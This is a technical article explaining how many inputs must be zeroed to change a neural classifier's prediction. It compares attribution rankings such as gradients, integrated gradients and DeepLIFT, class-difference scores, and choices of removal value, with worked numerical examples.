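# How many inputs must be zeroed to change a neural classifier's prediction

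## What the removal count measures

A trained classifier takes a list of numbers and predicts a class, for example, that a tissue sample is blood, a web page is adult content, or a photograph shows a bus. To find the removal count, an analyst ranks the inputs by how much they seem to matter, then removes them one at a time from the top, usually by setting each to zero, and reruns the classifier after each removal. The removal count is the number of inputs removed when the predicted class first changes. Researchers have used it to explain single decisions, to assess how stable a class is, and to grade the methods that produce the rankings.

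### From features to a predicted class

Each input is a feature, such as the expression level of a gene, the frequency of a word, the brightness of a pixel, or a whole region of an image. A neural classifier passes the features through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a nonlinear function to them, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) includes a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It takes a 28 × 28 image as 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers that produce 400 numbers each, and ends with a layer that produces ten logits, one for each digit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret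 a logit as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Softmax, a standard last step, converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

probability of class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The probabilities add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits, so both give the same predicted class. Suppose a classifier of tissue samples outputs, for one sample, logits of 4.0 for blood, 2.5 for brain and 1.0 for skin. The probabilities are then 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, and the prediction is blood.

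Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing. The logit gap is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. Here, blood has a gap of 1.5 over brain and 3.0 over skin. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a gap of 1.5 makes blood about 4.5 times as probable as brain. The prediction changes when the gap to any other class falls below zero.

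### From the logit gap to a count

Suppose the three logits come from just four features, and that each logit is a plain sum of what the features contribute.

| Feature | Blood | Brain | Skin | Contribution to the blood–brain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

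Removing A deletes its row, which lowers the logits to 2.5, 2.0 and 0.8 and shrinks the gap to brain to 0.5. Removing B as well leaves 1.3, 1.6 and 0.7. The gap is now −0.3, so the predicted class is brain and the removal count is 2. An analyst who had ranked C first, then A, then B would have reported 3 for the same sample and classifier. Removing feature D alone would widen the gap to 2.1 because, although D adds to the logit for blood, it adds more to the logit for brain.

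Let c be the class the classifier predicts for the original input. The removal count is the smallest k for which the classifier predicts a class other than c after the analyst replaces the first k features in the ranking. Such a k may not exist, because the classifier assigns a class even to an input with every feature removed, and if that class is c, the prediction may never change. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, dropped inputs with no such k from their analysis. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) calls the count the "switching point" and limits explanations to 30 features.

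In a real network the contributions do not add up, because the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a small example. Three features all equal 1, the score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 = 22, and the decision is positive whenever the score is at least 1. The paper computes importance weights with SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's effect over the possible orders of adding the features. A3 gets a weight of 10 and the other two get 6 each. But A3 has no bearing on the decision, since the score without it is still 2. An analyst who follows the SHAP ranking removes A3, then A1 (score 1, still positive), then A2 (score 0), and reports a count of 3, although removing only A1 and A2 would have changed the decision.

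Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes this case, since A3 then gets zero and the other two features get 0.5 each. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a different rule, with score A1·A2, yields exactly the same weights, even though removing either feature is enough to change the decision under that rule. Importance weights therefore don't determine how many features it takes to change a decision, which is why the next step is to remove features.

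### Three uses for one number

Someone who wants an explanation of one decision cares mostly about which features were removed, and the count is just the length of that list. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost describe a web page that a classifier labelled as adult content until they removed six words. One of the six was "welcome"; adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age. Such a list is useful only if every item on it is needed. Removing a set of features that includes A3 from the example above changes the decision, but listing A3 misinforms the reader because its removal wasn't needed.

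To measure stability, the analyst averages the counts over many inputs of a class and takes a high average as a sign that the class prediction is hard to change. This interpretation depends heavily on how the features are ranked. A count of 40 proves that zeroing some set of 40 features changes the prediction, so the smallest such set has at most 40 features. It could have only three, and the count alone can't show how far below 40 it is.

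The count's remaining use is to test the ranking method itself. A faithful ranking puts the features the classifier relied on first, so removing only a few from the top should change the class. Ideally, one would compare each count with the size of the smallest set of features whose removal changes the decision. Serrano and Smith point out that the number of subsets grows exponentially, so they compare rankings with each other. If another ranking repeatedly changes the decision with fewer removals, the ranking being tested is a poor indicator of importance. A similar measure is common in current work. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) replaces the top k features, for k from 0 to 10, and compares the fraction of predictions that change with the average fraction over 20 random orders. As long as no prediction changes back as k increases, the fraction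 for the top k features is the share of inputs whose removal count is k or less. Other faithfulness tests measure how far the score drops or how well the attribution scores add up to the output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that these measures are not equivalent.

A single count depends on the input, the classifier, the ranking and the removal value. Someone measuring stability would therefore welcome a count of 40, while someone scoring rankings might see it as a poor result. In the tissue example, the ranking alone raised the count from 2 to 3, and the sample sat just as firmly in its class. Even an excellent ranking can produce a high count if the input contains repeated evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes aerial and satellite scenes in which the same kind of land cover appears in several separate places,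 so removing a few highly ranked pixels barely changes the prediction. The quality of the classifier also affects the ranking. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) notes that a random classifier will produce random heatmaps, a heatmap being a ranking of pixels drawn as an image.

Each use of the removal count requires its own assumptions. For the count to explain a prediction, the removal value must represent absence, and the list must contain only inputs needed to change the prediction. For it to compare rankings, the classifier, inputs and removal value must be the same for both. Measuring stability probably requires the strongest assumptions. The ranking must find a set close in size to the smallest one that changes the prediction, and do so about equally well for every class. Otherwise, differences in the count between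 classes may reflect how well the ranking worked.

### What "absent" means in the counterfactual

A removal count supports the counterfactual statement that the predicted class would have been different had these features been absent. Fernández-Loría and colleagues treat this as a causal claim in a narrow sense. It is unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to the system can change the input and look at the output. But the claim is only about the system. If zeroing a gene's expression level changes the prediction from "blood" to "brain", we can't infer from this what would happen to a tissue that stopped expressing the gene.

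The removal count depends largely on what it means for an input to be "absent". For documents the meaning is clear. Martens and Provost observe that deleting every occurrence of a word sets its variable to zero, the value it would have in a document without the word. An income of zero, however, is a very low income, and a credit model would presumably treat it as one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore generalize zeroing by letting the analyst fix in advance whatever replacement value suits the application, such as the population average or, for a card payment made abroad, the cardholder's home country.

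They also point out that the approach fits decisions that need evidence. If a fraud system approves transactions by default, removing evidence from an approved transaction will usually leave it approved.

Another family of counterfactual explanations lets a feature change to any value. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan and would have received it with £45,000. The income is raised, not removed, and the aim is to find the smallest change that produces the other outcome, the "closest possible world". Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, select influential features one by one and then compute new values for them. In a film review, their method replaces "Perfect"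 with "Shoddy", whereas a removal test would only delete "Perfect".

An applicant who wants the loan needs to know about the £45,000, while removal is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what evidence the refusal rested on. The two counts also aren't interchangeable. If the removal value is one that a feature may take, the minimum number of features that must be altered to change the prediction is never larger than the minimum number that must be removed. It can be far smaller, because setting one feature to an extreme value may affect the prediction more than setting a dozen to zero.

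### Where the test comes from

Researchers in several fields developed the procedure for different purposes. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2014, looked for small sets of words whose removal changes a document's class. In 2015, Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping, in which they reversed the highest-scoring pixels of handwritten digits first and tracked the fall in the classifier's output. Samek and colleagues extended it to regions of colour photographs the same year. Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights, which a text model uses to combine its representations of words or sentences, until the decision changed. Fiosina, Fiosins and Bonn (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Augmentation of Small RNA Expression Profiles*, set the expression of small RNA molecules to zero one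 after another and averaged the counts to measure each tissue class's stability.

Pixel-flipping is a related method because it also ranks the inputs and alters them step by step. However, it records how the classifier's score falls and does not stop when the predicted class changes.

### The analyst's choices, in order

Two analysts can report very different counts for the same trained network without either making a mistake. To make a count reproducible, an analyst has to decide and record the following.

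1. Freeze the classifier and choose the inputs, including whether to keep those it gets wrong. Serrano and Smith keep them, since an explanation can be faithful to a wrong prediction.
2. Fix what one feature is. Samek and colleagues removed blocks of 9 × 9 pixels in 2015, and five blocks are not five pixels.
3. Choose the attribution score that ranks the features, and decide whether it concerns the predicted class alone or the difference between that class and a rival. Decide also whether to rank once or again after every removal. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) ranks once per example.
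4. Choose the removal value. The same time-series study offers a zero, a uniform value and a training average. An average has its own difficulty in the freight study, where 43 of the 47 features are yes-or-no indicators that never take such a value in a real shipment.
5. Say which change ends the count: a change to one named rival (a targeted flip) or to any other class (an untargeted flip).
6. Decide whether to follow the ranking until the class changes and stop, or to go on and search for a smaller set.
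7. Set a limit on the number of removals, and say what becomes of the inputs whose class has not changed by then.
8. Decide how to average the counts, and what to compare them with. Removal in random order is the usual minimum.

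## Ranking the features

A removal test removes features in order of their attribution scores, which estimate how much each feature contributed to some output f(x) of the classifier, usually a logit. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the ideal score for feature j would be how much f falls when x_j is set to zero. But that amount depends on which other features are still present, so one list of scores can't be right for every step of the removal. The common methods handle this problem differently, and some need far more runs of the network than others.

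### Gradients and single removals

The gradient score of feature j is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j, the rate at which f changes when x_j changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the scores of all features in one forward pass and one backward pass. The score doesn't account for how far x_j is from zero, so a gene can have a large score even if its expression level is only 0.01 and setting it to zero would barely change f.

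Gradient times input corrects for this at no real extra cost by using x_j · ∂f/∂x_j. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes the method as treating the network as a linear model:

f(x) ≈ f(0) + sum over j of x_j · ∂f/∂x_j

In a network that really was linear, the score would equal the fall in f from zeroing the feature.

A more direct method is to remove each feature alone, record f(x) − f(x with x_j removed), and put the feature back before trying the next. This needs no approximation, but it takes one forward pass per feature. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (Movva, Greenside and colleagues, 2019) uses DNA sequences of 145 letters, so trying all three substitutions at every position takes 435 forward passes per sequence. The small-RNA classifier of Fiosina and colleagues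 has about 2,500 inputs, so removing each one alone would take about 2,500 passes per tissue sample.

### Saturation in a three-input network

Cost isn't the only drawback of single removal. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced the DeepLIFT method, use a network with two inputs to show where both gradients and single removals fail. Adding a weak third input makes the effect on a ranking visible:

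y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.1·x3

ReLU is a standard nonlinear function that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Let the network predict class 1 if y exceeds 0.5, and let the input be (1, 1, 1). The argument of ReLU is then −1, so ReLU returns 0 and y is 1.1. With all three inputs at zero, ReLU returns 1 and y is 0.

ReLU is flat wherever its argument is negative, so the derivatives of y with respect to x1 and x2 are both 0, and the derivative with respect to x3 is 0.1. Since every input equals 1, gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.1). Single removal gives the same scores. Zeroing x1 raises the argument of ReLU from −1 to 0, where ReLU still returns 0, so y stays at 1.1. Zeroing x2 also leaves y unchanged, while zeroing x3 lowers it to 1.0. Both methods rank x3 first, although x1 and x2 together account for 1.0 of the output of 1.1.

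The cause is saturation. The output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 2, so zeroing either x1 or x2 lowers it to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. The same pattern occurs in real data. Movva and colleagues describe stretches of DNA with two neighbouring protein-binding sites, either of which is enough to switch on a gene. An accurate classifier would make the same prediction with one site destroyed, so destroying one site at a time would not show that either matters.

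Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation throughout a large image classifier. They scaled the pixel values of thirty random photographs from zero to their actual level and measured the score of the predicted class. For most images, the score flattened at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits flattened too, so softmax was not the cause. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Zeroing those areas raised the probability of "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997, so the gradient had ranked irrelevant pixels highly.

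Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients shrink once the network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, ranking features by gradient works worst for confident predictions, which are also likely to require zeroing many inputs to change.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by also collecting gradients on the way there. The analyst picks a reference input r, often all zeros, and moves in a straight line from r to x:

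score of j = (x_j − r_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j along the line from r to x

In the three-input network with a zero reference, the point a fraction α of the way along the line from the reference to the input is (α, α, α). The argument of ReLU there is 1 − 2α, which is positive for the first half of the line. So the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are both 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and each averages 0.5. The derivative with respect to x3 is 0.1 throughout, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

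These scores add up to 1.1, exactly the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property completeness. Software approximates the average by computing the gradient at m points, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Completeness lets the analyst check, with little extra computation, whether m is large enough. With only five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the scores for the small network are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1, so five points are too few.

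Several theorems identify integrated gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, however, that each theorem fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. The straight-line path and the reference input are still choices, and the feature ranking depends on them.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it does so unit by unit inside the network. One forward pass on the reference input records the reference activation of every unit, and a second pass records the activations on the actual input. The difference between the two is Δ, so Δt is the change in an output t and Δx_j the change in feature j. The method then divides Δt among the features so that the contributions C add up to it:

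sum over j of C(Δx_j, Δt) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement summation-to-delta. It is the same condition as completeness.

DeepLIFT uses multipliers to carry contributions through many layers. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution divided by the change in x, m = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx, which is like a derivative over a finite step. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If x feeds several units h, and these feed t, the multiplier from x to t is the sum over h of (multiplier from x to h) × (multiplier from h to t). One backward pass therefore computes the scores for all features.

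In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a nonlinear function of one argument, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in argument. In the three-input network, the argument of ReLU goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, a change of −2, while its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, although the derivative at the input is 0. The weights from x1 into the argument and from ReLU into y are both −1, so the multiplier from x1 to y is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The scores are again (0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

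Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 when x = 10.1, and zeroing x would remove only that 0.1. Gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 and the constant a score of −10, but just below x = 10 it gives both a score of zero. Rescale gives x a score of 0.1 when x = 10.1. In a ranking, the inflated score of 10.1 could push a nearly inactive feature to the top.

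Rescale can give misleading scores when positive and negative influences cancel inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). With x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and a zero reference, ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. Feature x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through ReLU, for a total of 0, and x2 gets the entire output of 2. Integrated gradients also gives (0, 2), even though zeroing x1 would reduce the output to 0.

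The RevealCancel rule splits the change in a unit's argument into a positive part P and a negative part N. It credits P with the average of two effects, that of adding P to the reference alone and that of adding it after N:

effect of P = ½[g(u + P) − g(u)] + ½[g(u + N + P) − g(u + N)]

Here g is the nonlinear function and u is the reference value of its argument. The formula for N is the same with P and N swapped. In the example, P = 3 and N = −2, so the effect of P is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 and the effect of N is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 3) = −1. x1 gets 3 − 2 = 1, and x2 gets 1. Single removal would give each of them 2, for a total of twice the output, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. In the three-input network, where either x1 or x2 was enough, single removal gave both of them zero.

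RevealCancel leaves the three-input scores at (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), since x1 and x2 push the argument of ReLU in the same direction. Rescale is sometimes the better rule. If a unit responds only above a threshold and the input below it is noise, Rescale gives that input zero, while RevealCancel may give it some credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore also tried mixing the rules, with Rescale in the early layers of a DNA classifier and RevealCancel in the last. Because the choice of rule can change the scores, an analyst has to report which one produced a ranking. In their methods section, Fiosina and colleagues report the reference (all zeros) and the software version, but not the rule.

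| Method | Score of feature j | Passes through the network | Scores at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂x_j | 1 forward, 1 backward | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Gradient times input | x_j · ∂f/∂x_j | 1 forward, 1 backward | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Single removal | f(x) − f(x with x_j removed) | 1 forward, plus 1 per feature | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Integrated gradients | (x_j − r_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j from r to x | m forward, m backward | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |
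| DeepLIFT | (x_j − r_j) × multiplier | 2 forward, 1 backward | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |

The last two rows agree because the small network has only one nonlinear layer. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that Rescale amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves further conditions under which the two methods agree, exactly or approximately, and reformulates Rescale so that it is as easy to program as an ordinary gradient.

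In deeper networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can differ, and DeepLIFT's attributions then depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT as lacking implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. For inputs that are never negative, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function. At (3, 1), with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. If a third feature added 1.7 to the output, Rescale would rank it first in the first network and second in the other. This risk is small when comparing inputs of one trained classifier but larger when comparing two classifiers with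 different architectures.

The reference should use the same value that replaces removed inputs. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain how the output changes between the reference and the actual input, so a ranking computed against an average explains a different change from setting inputs to zero. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) used zeros as the reference in *RIDDLE* for yes-or-no medical records, where zero means a diagnosis is absent, and mentioned population rates as an alternative. Movva and colleagues instead used shuffled versions of each DNA sequence as references.

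### Why the rival class belongs in the score

With several classes instead of the single output considered so far, let C(j, k) be the attribution score of feature j for the logit of class k. A flip from the predicted class k to another class k′ depends on the gap between their logits, and C(j, k) alone doesn't measure a feature's effect on that gap. Removing a feature that supports both classes equally can lower the logit of k a lot without changing the gap.

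Summation-to-delta shows what to use instead. The scores C(j, k) add up to the change in the logit of k from the reference to the input, and the scores C(j, k′) do the same for k′. Subtracting one from the other gives

sum over j of [C(j, k) − C(j, k′)] = gap at the input − gap at the reference

The class-difference score C(j, k) − C(j, k′) is therefore feature j's share of the gap. Suppose a classifier of tissue samples has these scores, and that the contributions simply add up:

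| Feature | Score for blood | Score for brain | Class-difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| F | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| G | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Total | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

Ranking the features by their score for blood alone gives the order E, F, G, H, while ranking them by the class-difference score gives F, G, E, H. Removing E only shrinks the gap between blood and brain from 0.8 to 0.7, but removing F reduces it to −0.2 and changes the prediction to brain. E could be a gene that is active in every tissue.

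Kim and colleagues trained a network to predict race and ethnicity from about 15,000 features of medical records and added up each feature's DeepLIFT scores over all test patients. A diagnosis of hypertension raised the scores of all four classes. For the class "Black", a screening mammogram scored higher (425,450) than abdominal pain (374,665). For "White", the mammogram scored 414,514 and abdominal pain 343,653. Subtracting the "White" scores from the "Black" scores gives 10,936 for the mammogram and 31,012 for abdominal pain, which reverses their order. These are totals over many patients, and the order for any one patient may differ.

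Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the same idea to concepts, recurring visual patterns that they extract automatically from an image classifier. They run integrated gradients on the logit gap, with a zero reference. Some of the concepts that matter most for "beagle" do little to distinguish a beagle from an English foxhound, because they raise both logits by similar amounts. More concepts clearly favour "beagle" when the alternative is a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with a beagle less often. Splitting each score into its effects on the two logits shows whether a small difference comes from a weak concept or from two strong effects that cancel.

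Ranking features by their effect on the choice between two classes takes little extra computation. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that the last layer of a classifier is usually linear, so the choice depends only on the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. An analyst can treat that difference as a single output and attribute it to the inputs in one run. To build a table of all classes, the analyst can instead do one run per class and subtract the scores for each pair.

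In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) instead use an image of the rival class as the reference input. They train a second network to turn an image of class k into a similar image of class k′, which serves as the reference for gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The resulting scores suit a test that swaps regions between the two images, but in a test that sets inputs to zero, the reference doesn't match the replacement value.

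An untargeted flip has no named rival, so the analyst has to choose how to combine the other classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compare the plain gradient of the predicted class's logit with three alternatives. These subtract from it the mean gradient of the other classes, the gradient of the runner-up, or an average of the rivals' gradients weighted by each rival's share of their total probability. With the earlier probabilities for brain (0.175) and skin (0.039), the weights are 0.82 and 0.18.

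Eriksson and colleagues changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction each score indicated. Across nine networks, the plain gradient and the mean version raised the target logit, while the runner-up and weighted versions raised the probability and the accuracy, which are what matter for a flip. The mean version does little because most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have little chance of becoming the prediction. Subtracting the runner-up is the simpler of the two methods that worked, but the prediction may eventually change to a class other than the initial runner-up. If there are few enough classes, the safest procedure is to make one ranking for each competing class and try them all.

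### Logits or probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether to attribute a class's logit or its probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the main argument against using a single logit. Adding the same quantity t(x) to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of t to every logit's gradient. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore produce very different rankings. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack that adds a t depending on one corner of the image. The altered network makes the same predictions as the original, but its logit heatmaps are badly distorted. According to the paper, the problem extends to DeepLIFT.

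Probabilities have a different problem. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a probability computed from a single logit equal to x1 + x2, with a zero reference. With inputs 50 and 0, the probability is practically 1 and the contributions are 0.5 and 0. With 100 and 100, it is still practically 1, but now the contributions are 0.25 each. Feature x1 has doubled its contribution to the logit and its score has halved. For gradients, the derivative of the probability p of class k is

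∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) × [∂(logit of k)/∂x_j − weighted average over the rivals of ∂(logit of rival)/∂x_j]

with the same weights as above. So the gradient of a probability already contains a comparison with the rivals. But the factor p(1 − p) vanishes as p approaches 1. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows a photograph of an axolotl that a network classifies with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, where the heatmap for the probability fails to highlight the animal. Cai recommends attributing the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the scores from vanishing, but the plain logit in the sum brings back its sensitivity to t(x).

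The vanishing factor affects rankings less than this example suggests. It is the same for all features of one input, so it doesn't change the order of gradient scores until they become too small for the computer to represent. In integrated gradients, the factor varies along the line and can change the order. Lerma and Lucas still favour probabilities for such methods, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that these methods work better with logits.

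A targeted flip avoids the dispute because t(x) cancels in the logit gap, and the gap keeps growing after the probability has levelled off at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean score over all classes from each logit score, which helps when reading one class's scores alone. This correction doesn't change the class-difference score, because the mean cancels there too.

### Signed or absolute scores

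A removal test should rank features by signed score, from highest to lowest. Feature H in the tissue table has a class-difference score of −0.7. Ranking by absolute value would place it second, but removing it widens the gap from 0.8 to 1.5. The point where the scores turn negative is a warning because, according to the scores, further removals will strengthen the prediction.

Some sources recommend absolute values because they have a different goal. In the backdoor benchmark, plain gradient methods did best with absolute values, while integration methods kept their signs. Eckstein and colleagues take absolute values for gradient times input. Absolute values can help locate the pixels that affect an output, but they don't show whether a pixel raises or lowers it. Visser and colleagues chose integrated gradients over an established variance-based method partly because variance is never negative,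 so it can't show which class a concept supports. An analyst who wants absolute values has to subtract one class's score from the other's first and then take the absolute value of the difference, which is 0.1 for feature E. For a feature that scores 2 for blood and −2 for brain, subtracting the absolute values would give 0 instead of 4.

### Ranking once or after every removal

All of these scores describe the original input, so they may no longer apply once a few features have been removed. Saturation makes this likely, because a feature with a score of zero can become decisive after its duplicate is removed. Fiosina and colleagues rank the features once and then remove them in that order. In their image experiment, Eriksson and colleagues compute new scores at every step, but they change pixel values slightly rather than removing pixels.

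DeepLIFT's reference activations stay the same, so each further ranking takes only one forward pass on the altered input and one backward pass. If the removal value equals the reference, the features already removed score zero, and the remaining scores add up to the remaining change in the gap. Single removal takes much more computation because every remaining feature must be tested before each removal. Removing 40 of 2,500 features this way takes 99,220 forward passes.

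Whether to rank the features once or again after every removal depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst grading a ranking method should rank once, because re-ranking would test a series of explanations instead of the one a user would see. An analyst looking for a small set of features has good reason to re-rank after every removal, especially if the classifier saturates.

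## Choosing the value that stands for "removed"

A network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, can't process an image with a hole in it. Text models and vision transformers allow something closer to true removal because they process a list of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), and the analyst can delete tokens from the list.

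### What each removal value tests

| Removal value | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would it predict if this feature were zero? |
| Training average | What would it predict if this feature were typical? |
| Blurred region | What would it predict without the fine detail here? |
| Mask token | What would it predict if an unknown word stood here? |
| Shorter input | What would it predict for a text without this word? |
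| Sampled values | What does it predict on average over values that fit the rest of the input? |

Blurring a region or filling it with its average colour leaves its rough colours in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, a 2020 paper, compares eight ways of covering segments of an image: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own average. The average hid the least from the classifier, and even less when the segments were small, because a small segment is already nearly one colour. A patch of sky filled with its average blue still looks like sky. A count of how many segments must be removed to change the prediction may therefore be high only because the replacement leaves much of the evidence in place.

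Deleting a word from a text can create new evidence, as when removing "not" turns "not good" into praise. It also shifts the position of every later word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the shift with attention masking, which stops every other position from using the removed token without moving the remaining tokens.

Sampled values look the most natural, but they can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An image generator filling in the background would paint more snow, so the prediction wouldn't change even though the ranking had correctly put the snow first. The same would happen with two genes that rise and fall together, because a model of the data could infer either one from the other. Sampling therefore tests whether the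 classifier needs information from a feature that the other features don't already provide.

### When zero means absence

Zero means absence in word counts and yes-or-no medical records, but not in every dataset. Many analysts standardise their data by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then means "average", so zeroing a feature replaces it with its average. To represent a true zero for a gene with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the analyst must enter −3. Images have a similar problem because black may itself be evidence, for example of a night scene. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, standardised breast MRI scans and used −10 for "black" and 10 for "white", both outside the range of their test images.

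Expression data often run from 0 to 1, with 0 for the lowest value of each gene in the training data and 1 for the highest. If a gene's raw expression was never below 200, zero stands for 200. More importantly, zeroing can never test evidence that consists in a low value. Suppose a classifier uses two scaled genes, P and Q, and the logit gap between blood and brain is

gap = P − 2Q + 0.4

A sample has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1, so the gap is 0.8 and the classifier predicts blood. The training averages are 0.3 for P and 0.6 for Q. Q is unusually low in this sample, which is the main reason the classifier favours blood over brain.

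| Genes replaced | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| P and Q | 0.4 | −0.5 |

If removed features are set to zero, no removal changes the prediction and the sample is unresolved, but replacing Q alone with its average changes the prediction to brain, for a count of 1. This limit of zeroing matters for analyses that zero expression levels, as Fiosina and colleagues did. Averages also have a limit, because replacing a feature that is already at its average changes nothing.

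### Flips caused by unusual inputs

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the classifier inputs unlike its training data. Probably no real tissue has 40 of its most active genes at their lowest levels. If the prediction changes for such a sample, it may be because the input is strange rather than because evidence was removed. This is less of a worry for word counts, because most documents lack most words, and a web page with six words deleted is still fairly ordinary.

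In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the drop to 0.5% came mainly from their unfamiliar appearance.

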